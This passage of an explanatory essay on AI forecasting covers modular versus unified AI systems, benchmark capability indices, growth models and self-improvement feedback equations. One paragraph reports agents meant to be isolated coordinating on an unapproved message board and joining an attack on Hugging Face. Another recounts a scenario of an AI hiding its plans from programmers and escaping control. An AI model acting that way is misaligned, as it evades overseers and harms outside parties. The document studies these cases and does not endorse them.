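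Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a more substantial example. It is a workbench in which mathematicians direct AI agents that search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *AI co-mathematician*. They report that it helped researchers solve open problems and found references the researchers had overlooked.

It also scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, the highest of any system evaluated at the time. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by one of the problem setters, describes Tier 4 as work for a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student. Epoch AI added the tier after models did unexpectedly well on the easier ones, where their scores rose from 2% at launch to between 10% and 25% within months.

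The co-mathematician's record didn't last long. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 97.6%. The model was tested on a corrected set of 43 problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 points. As in the programming contest, a better model outperformed an elaborate system built on an earlier one. The workbench could still be useful with a newer model, since its main purpose is to help people research questions whose answers aren't yet known.

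Laboratories also run many agents at once, and these can organise themselves in ways nobody planned. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described an extreme case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had become something like an organisation, although about 500 of them did not join the attack.

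### The same model under two harnesses

The best recent evidence that separate parts matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

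The 37-point difference came from the harness, the software around the model. Few public comparisons isolate the harness so well, since the model, benchmark and date were all the same. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models.

This is evidence for modularity at the system level, but not for a world of specialists, because managing context helps on any long task and the harness would score nothing without the model. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work well with these features, in which case the model and harness are parts of one design, even though engineers can separate them. The cycle that Schiestle and Imbrie describe suggests a test. If later models learn to manage their own context, the gap between the two harnesses should shrink.

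### GPT-5's model router

OpenAI released a modular system to a mass audience in August 2025. The *GPT-5* system card describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on how users behave, such as when they switch models by hand. Users who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models.

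OpenAI described this as "a unified system", though at the system level it was plainly modular. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called it a "weird hybrid". He noted that programmers who paid for direct access got a simpler choice of three model sizes, each with four levels of reasoning effort, which let them do their own routing.

GPT-5's parts differed in speed and depth rather than subject. It had no separate models for law and chemistry, so it is much better evidence for the argument from cost than for a division of labour by field.

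OpenAI also presented the router as temporary, writing in the system card that it planned to merge the abilities into a single model "in the near future". A model with adjustable reasoning effort already partly does this, because it can answer quickly or slowly with the same parameters. In December 2025, Wired reported in *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* that people on the free and cheapest plans would get the fast model by default and would have to choose the reasoning model themselves. This change removed automatic routing for most users but did not merge the models.

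By September 2026, OpenAI's flagship had a single name, GPT-6 Astra. The name GPT-5 had covered several models, so a single name doesn't establish whether OpenAI carried out its plan. Other developers probably still use some form of routing. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists the leader of its September index as *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, which suggests that a second model takes over some requests.

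### Whose picture fits better?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler's 2019 report had missed the importance of foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. He read the report as predicting that people would train a new model for each job, starting with the cheapest jobs. This became wasteful once a good model needed an enormous training run. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but that a general model costs $999 billion and each task then costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but the next hundred cost $100 billion in total instead of $100 trillion. Automation would then arrive all at once, contrary to what Hanson expected.

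Barnett also concluded that only a few firms could afford to build the base models and that most AI systems would descend from one of these, so a flaw in a base model could spread through the economy. He still expected specialised versions to save on running costs, especially for tasks such as translation, which need much less general ability than a chief executive's job.

Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, disputed this in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He made the point about ChatGPT's shared memories described earlier, and argued that the copies also have largely the same values, so counting them separately is misleading. He wrote that AI could have become an economy of services that firms combine like ordinary products, but that the field had instead produced "three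 big labs with three big foundation models".

Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described, and did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. He said its values could also vary with its instructions. He added that even a very general model might do specialised work, since human assistants are general too and people still divide their labour. Kokotajlo answered that companies were moving towards agents, and that different instructions would probably not be enough to make copies work against one another.

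Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things, and the record looks different depending on what is counted. A thousand running copies of one model are a thousand agents, but they share one set of weights (another name for parameters) and may have one owner. Kokotajlo mostly counted weights and owners, while Barnett mostly counted agents.

| Prediction | What it is about | Record to October 2026 |
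|---|---|---|
| Drexler: different tasks use separately developed systems | Weights | Mostly wrong: a few base models cover a wide range of tasks, with exceptions such as AlphaFold |
| Drexler: systems learn in development and stay fixed in use | Weights | Mostly right, though AlphaProof went on training during the 2024 olympiad |
| Drexler: people use bounded services, not one agent with open-ended goals | Running agents | Right for GPT-4; less clear now that agents work for longer and exchange messages |
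| Kokotajlo: copies will act as one, without factions | Running agents | Unsettled: hundreds of agents cooperated in July 2026, and hundreds did not join |
| Yudkowsky: one project gets far ahead of everyone else | Owners | Not so far: two companies reached the same olympiad score within days |

Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky had predicted AI development better than Drexler. He pointed to a 2017 Facebook comment in which Yudkowsky imagined a research AI inside a single company. Its workings are hard to read, it improves parts of itself, and it learns to hide its plans from the programmers. Kokotajlo found this prophetic mainly because it is set in one laboratory and ends with one unified agent. Barnett thought the opacity of neural networks was already obvious in 2017. He also expected self-improvement to come from AIs that assist human researchers, with people gradually dropping out, rather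 than from one network that rewrites itself during training.

Yudkowsky's account of how concentrated AI development would be has held up better than Drexler's. So far, no single system has escaped control and overtaken the world, which is the outcome that would most clearly distinguish his account from Drexler's. This isn't strong evidence against him, because he expected that outcome only after AI had become much more capable.

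Drexler judges his own predictions more favourably. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that compound systems "have become dominant" and that the orchestration of many components is now central. The source he cites, a 2024 article from Berkeley's AI research group, makes the weaker claim that compound systems "increasingly" produce the best results. He has better support for his observation that developers still train a model, freeze it, and then deploy it in thousands of different roles. This practice fits his separation of learning from use, but it also means that one set of weights fills all those roles.

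His proposals are harder to assess. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his 2023 reassessment, he recommends "open agencies rather than unitary agents", meaning that separate systems plan, criticise and act under human direction. He presents this as an option to consider, and accepts that dangerous unified agents might be easy to build.

Kokotajlo said that millions of different versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look like evidence for Drexler's view. In 2023 he saw this pattern only among smaller open models, such as Llama and Falcon. The olympiad pipelines built on open models since then fit the same pattern, and they also start from models smaller than the leading ones.

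## Whether AI ability can be measured by one number

Fitting a trend model requires measurements of the same quantity at several dates, but a single benchmark rarely provides them for long. GPT-2 would score zero on the mathematics tests that distinguish between recent models, and recent models would all get nearly full marks on the tests that were hard for GPT-2. To build a longer series, forecasters have to put results from different tests on one scale.

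### Joining tests together

Item-response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a close relative of it to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

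Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Take two invented tests, both with α = 2, and three models, of which only Y sat both tests:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | |
| Model Y | 95% | 27% |
| Model Z | | 73% |

Solving the formula for capability minus difficulty gives ln(score/(1 − score))/α. X's capability is therefore 0.5 units above the old test's difficulty. Y is 1.5 units above the old test and 0.5 below the new one, so the new test is 2 units harder. Z is 0.5 units above the new test, which makes it 2 units more capable than X. X and Z were never scored on the same test, so this comparison depends entirely on Y's scores on both.

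The real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with three scores or fewer. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method has no built-in tendency to rank newer models higher. The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

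Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predictions.

The spacing between scores depends partly on the assumed S-shaped curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ in this respect, because the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the data about equally well, so the S-curve is not the only shape consistent with the data.

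This matters for trend models because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. Ho and colleagues found that a fixed gain in capability went with a fixed multiple of the time horizon, and this relationship accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress in index points would appear as exponential growth in hours.

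### How far scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, which supports using the index as a summary. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The subject made little difference, as the medians for pairs in the same category and pairs in different categories both fell between 0.68 and 0.79.

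Researchers also use principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models. This sum is the first component, and the second component does the same for the remaining variation. If ten tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for only about 10% of the variation.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks and attributed about 66% of the variation to one general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for human intelligence tests as 40–60%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) needed a handful of components to explain most of the variation, and found that these rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within some model families.

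Later studies vary more in the models and tests they use. Krakauer had complete results for only 19 models, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the index, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines another set of benchmarks. *CogBattery* (2026) gives 54 models the kind of cognitive tests psychologists use on people.

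| Study | Tests | Share of the first component or factor | Dimensions that stood out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks | 90% | One |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 12 benchmarks | 79% | One |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks | 75% | One |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% | One, with a second on the borderline |
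| *CogBattery* | Cognitive tests | 39% | Two |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal-component analysis treats all variation as shared, whereas factor analysis, which produced the 75%, treats some as error specific to each test. The choice of tests also has a large effect. Ordinary benchmarks overlap a good deal, and *CogBattery* suggests that more basic tests overlap less, although a smaller selection of its own measures yielded only one dimension.

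Models score highly on Epoch AI's second component if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The second component seems to reflect what each company chose to work on.

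Krakauer found a different second component, which explained 7% of the variance and separated routine arithmetic and coding from harder mathematics and science. He argues that the general factor is now breaking up, because its share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But these groups contained only eight and four models, respectively. When he added models one at a time to a single sample, the share stayed above 90% on the same four benchmarks.

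Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that the leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation that the general factor had concealed, but the subtraction alone would produce about the same number. The general factor weights his five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one benchmark has to be offset by negative scores on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

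### Correlated scores without a general ability

Psychologists had the same dispute about people. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations would appear even without a general intelligence.

To apply Thomson's argument to AI, suppose that ability consists of 100 independent elements, so that a model's strength in one is unrelated to its strength in another, and that each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share 36 elements on average (60% of 60), and if all elements count equally, the correlation between the tests is 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of ten such tests would account for (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64%, of the variation. Ilić and Gignac's 66% is therefore about what his model produces with no general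 faculty.

The model has more trouble explaining higher correlations. The expected correlation equals the share of elements that each test uses, so Krakauer's average of 0.82 would require every test to use 82 elements out of 100, which seems high for tests as different as school arithmetic and general knowledge.

Training compute can account for the rest of the correlation between scores. If two companies, one with a legal model and the other with a chemistry model, both retrained every year with more compute, their scores would rise together almost perfectly although the models had no parts in common. Scores in a table of general models also rise together if later models had more compute and better methods for every subject. Krakauer tested for this by removing each benchmark's trend over time, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. This correction is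 incomplete, because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day. In *CogBattery*, models' scores on the first component had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of their parameter counts.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, and so is the amount developers spend on specialised training data. The difference matters for forecasting because, in the contingent world, the index keeps rising only while somebody funds progress in every ability.

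The sample also makes AI ability look more unified. Ho and colleagues avoided models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, and left out harnesses built for a single test. AlphaFold couldn't appear in the index. The correlations therefore describe how general models compare with one another, and don't show whether a collection of specialists would do better. A system that routes questions to different models could also produce perfectly correlated scores, since a benchmark records only the answers.

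### Different domains, different speeds

The time horizon is a more concrete measure than index points, but it varies widely with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Software, mathematics contests and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months.

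A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was just under two years behind. A forecaster could correct for that by adding two years to the date. Self-driving is harder to correct for because its horizon doubles only every 20 months. Over five years it would grow 8-fold, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold.

METR warns that any one of these results is noisy. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, so it used the relationship between task length and success from its software tasks. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests poor tools as much as poor reasoning. But WebArena, where models can read a page's code, gave similarly short horizons. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls AI capabilities "jagged" and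 predicts that horizons on economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude.

For some tasks, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR excluded such benchmarks from its main analysis. It kept only those where, for at least half of the models, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by at least 1.28.

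Many ordinary office tasks might fail that test. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models about 12,000 examples of work tasks from a US government list of occupations. Experienced workers rated 60% of the answers usable without editing. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

Mertens and colleagues express this as a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08 when they applied the same method to METR's software data. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), when a task becomes ten times longer. Starting from a 60% success rate, the two slopes imply:

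| | Ten times longer | A hundred times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks (slope −0.27) | 53% | 47% |
| METR's software tasks (slope −1.08) | 34% | 15% |

A slope of −0.27 means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.08, far below METR's minimum. A time horizon would therefore be a poor measure of performance on these tasks, and its growth could be misleading. Mertens and colleagues report that success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and that horizons doubled every 2.7 months. With METR's steeper slope, the same ten-point gain would imply a doubling time of about 11 months, so they prefer to track success rates.

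The study's design may have flattened the slope somewhat. Every task had to fit into a written prompt, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, which excludes long projects that involve files, software or other people. The task durations were also workers' own estimates, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that these would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which is unlikely.

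These results support using a single number in another respect, since newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most types of job. Average success ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair (counting only tasks with a substantial written part). However, larger models beat smaller ones of the same period mainly on short tasks.

### When the average hides the bottleneck

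One number is good enough for comparing general models on tasks like those in the benchmarks it is based on. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which leaves little for a second number to explain. One number can also be used to forecast performance on a different kind of task if the gap in performance between the two kinds has been stable.

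A single number works badly for predicting when a whole job will be automated. Suppose a job requires an eight-hour horizon in both software and computer use. The horizon starts at 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. Software reaches eight hours in 9 months and computer use in 32. An index that averages the two on a logarithmic scale starts at 14 minutes and reaches eight hours in 20 months, nearly a year too early for the job. The error would grow if computer use improved as slowly as self-driving. A person could handle the computer use in the meantime, but then the forecast is about a partly automated job.

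Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These help when the bottleneck is in one of those fields, but it may well be elsewhere. METR points out that the date of full automation probably depends on the last skills AI acquires, and that its own benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

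## What forecasting models measure and what they assume

To predict when AI will reach a given level of ability, forecasters need both a measure of ability and an account of what makes it grow. They can take some parts of that account from data, but must supply the rest by judgement. In 2008, when there was little data on AI to fit, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much judgement is acceptable.

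### Hanson's objection

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on his prediction that an AI would rapidly improve itself, because he expected too many jumps, bottlenecks and insights for any equation to capture. Hanson objected that nobody had tested the concepts behind the prediction. He wrote that it is very easy to invent a mechanism, and that forecasters should test a new one on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying it to the distant future. He preferred the economics of growth because hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing its theories with data.

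Yudkowsky replied that past data usually fit more than one theory. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The record is equally consistent with computing power depending on the date, on investment with diminishing returns, or on the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three theories fit because time, investment and research advanced together, but they lead to different predictions if investment stalls or if the researchers are programs running on the latest chips.

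Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, also questioned Hanson's grouping of human brains, farming, industry and future AI as sudden jumps in growth. He objected that anyone who accepts this grouping has nearly accepted the conclusion. He argued that someone could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what it does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would help with a poison that nobody had ever drunk. Hanson answered that his concepts came from research on economic growth, not from an arbitrary list of past events.

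### Growth in three phases

Hanson had already built a model of this kind in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which described two million years of world economic output as three exponential phases, each growing much faster than the last.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
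| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson added an earlier jump of about 150-fold, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. If another jump of similar size happened, the world economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The series has 54 data points, but this forecast is based on only three jumps, one of which isn't economic. Many of the points are partly guesswork because nobody recorded economic output in prehistory. The early figures combine population estimates with an assumption about income per person. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, which drew on genetic evidence.

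The models' close fit to past data is not much help in forecasting either. Hanson's preferred model, which lets each transition be sudden or gradual, had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for a simpler sum of four exponentials with the same number of adjustable parameters. Yet the simpler model puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The simpler model forecast 35-fold growth. His preferred model forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry 40 years too late.

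A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published a model of similar data, complains more generally that every curve fits unless the modeller says precisely how errors arise, because anything the curve misses counts as error. Hanson's model only partly meets his own standard, because economists had tested exponential growth thoroughly, but nobody could test a rule about jumps between phases on more than a few cases. In a later abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new phase.

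### Bio Anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from computing power is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report, usually known as Bio Anchors, combined three estimates to predict when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

The first was how much computation the training would need with the methods of 2020. Cotra took reference points, or anchors, from biology. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, a person who has lived for a billion seconds (about 32 years) has used about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, she put the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at around 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to values in between, which she got by estimating how much training a neural network about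 as powerful as a brain would need.

The second estimate was how much computation a developer could buy. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the largest country's economic output. The third estimate was algorithmic progress, which she expected to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050.

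The choice of anchor, which was almost entirely judgement, affected the forecast date far more than the price of hardware, which was the easiest input to measure. While budgets are still doubling every two years, cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms together multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, which is more than 40 years of progress at that rate. But if hardware prices halved every two years instead of every two and a half, a developer who needed ten more factors of ten would get there only about two years sooner.

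In 2008, Yudkowsky criticised an earlier forecast of this type by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had carefully estimated the brain's computing power in 1988, and his calculations implied that AI should arrive around the time of the debate. Yudkowsky pointed out that Moravec spent much less effort on whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain. That objection also applies to Cotra's forecast, although she meant her wide range of anchors to allow for it.

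Later measurements suggest that the assumed rates of progress were also a large source of error. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. That is a halving every seven and a half months, three to five times as fast as Cotra assumed. Taken together, the two trends give a tenfold gain in less than a year instead of 2.6 years. (The comparison is rough, because Cotra allowed for a faster rise in spending before 2025 and there are few data on training compute after 2024.)

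In a 2022 reassessment, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, because AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world. She also thought it more plausible that training methods needing relatively little compute would work. Her revised date therefore depended heavily on changes in judgement, including about what event she was forecasting.

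### Compute instead of the calendar

A trend line drawn against the calendar has no way to register a slowdown in spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to correct this by making the time horizon depend on compute. They start from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. The time horizon H is then

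H = constant × (A × C)^γ

where γ determines how much an increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Algorithms improve too, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers discover improvements by running experiments, which also use compute. In their model, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. They take that multiple from a study of OpenAI that put it at about 0.95. If compute for experiments and for training grows at the same rate, then

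growth rate of H = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth rate of compute

The horizon therefore grows at roughly 89% of the rate of compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, compute and the time horizon rose at nearly the same rate. Because compute grew steadily over the whole period, a trend based on compute and a trend based on the date fit the record about equally well, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about Moore's law. To separate the two, Whitfill and colleagues needed data in which compute varied while the date and the algorithms did not.

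Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are two families of openly available models. Each contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way. In both families, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had divided each model's compute between model size and training data.

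This evidence is useful but limited. Some of the 30 data points came from testing the same model on different benchmarks. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The points also levelled off slightly at the top. Allowing the line to bend raised the share of the variation explained only from 95% to 97%, but it changed the forecast a lot. The slowdown they considered delayed a one-week horizon by two years with a straight line and by seven years with a bent one.

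The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under these plans, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

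Those dates depend on a spending plan that OpenAI can change at any time, but the link between compute and horizons does not. That link would fail if horizons began to grow much faster while compute growth did not speed up, because something other than compute would have to be responsible.

AI that does research is the obvious candidate, but the model excludes it by assumption. In the main version, only compute improves algorithms, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. This suggests that leaving out human researchers, whose numbers change slowly, makes little difference, but it doesn't show what a large, sudden increase in AI researchers would do.

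### When research speeds up research

Another family of models puts this feedback at the centre. They borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate. If A is the level of technology and R the amount of research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much additional research speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

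If people do all the research, R depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does it, and that every doubling of A also doubles R, because better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. For example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer. On the superexponential curve in the toy forecast at the start, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to λ being about 0.15 greater than β.

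This makes precise a criticism Hanson made at the end of the 2008 debate. He wrote that if you choose two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, "including diminishing returns", the mathematics can suggest growth to infinity. Usually, he said, dozens of factors influence one another and the total still grows exponentially. In the equation, β represents the diminishing returns. Whether the feedback outweighs them therefore depends on the sizes of two numbers, which researchers can try to estimate.

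### Why the numbers are hard to estimate

History reveals the ratio of λ to β much more easily than either number alone. Suppose that research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for years. For the growth of A to stay constant, the boost from more research must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. This means that

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Values of 0.4 and 0.4 would fit such a record exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.9. The ratio shows whether growth will accelerate, but not how quickly, because the speed depends on the difference between the two values.

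Both growth rates are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for all methods combined. Their data on research effort are staff numbers at AI companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, but not every employee is a researcher. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI models as researchers. This spending may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

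Research effort is itself a mixture of labour and compute, and AI may increase one without the other. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the compute for experiments stays the same. A standard formula for combining them is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, E is experimental compute, and ρ depends on how easily one can replace the other. If they replace each other easily (ρ = ½), research effort rises about 30-fold. If they don't (ρ = −1), it doesn't even double, because the additional researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

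In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on several AI companies and changes in the relative cost of staff and compute. Their two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour and compute were good substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed supply of chips. The other version allowed for experiments becoming more expensive as the best models grow. In that version, labour and compute were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold progress back.

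The disagreement comes from what counts as a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a company's growing stock of chips can run many more experiments each year. If they have to test ideas at close to full scale, each experiment uses far more compute than it did a few years ago, and the same stock of chips can run far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

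### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking only whether the feedback is strong enough at present. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. It requires

(λ/β) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

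They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, each additional point on the index took roughly 15% more effective compute. They put λ/β at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each index point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

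That conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates listed in the paper and keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

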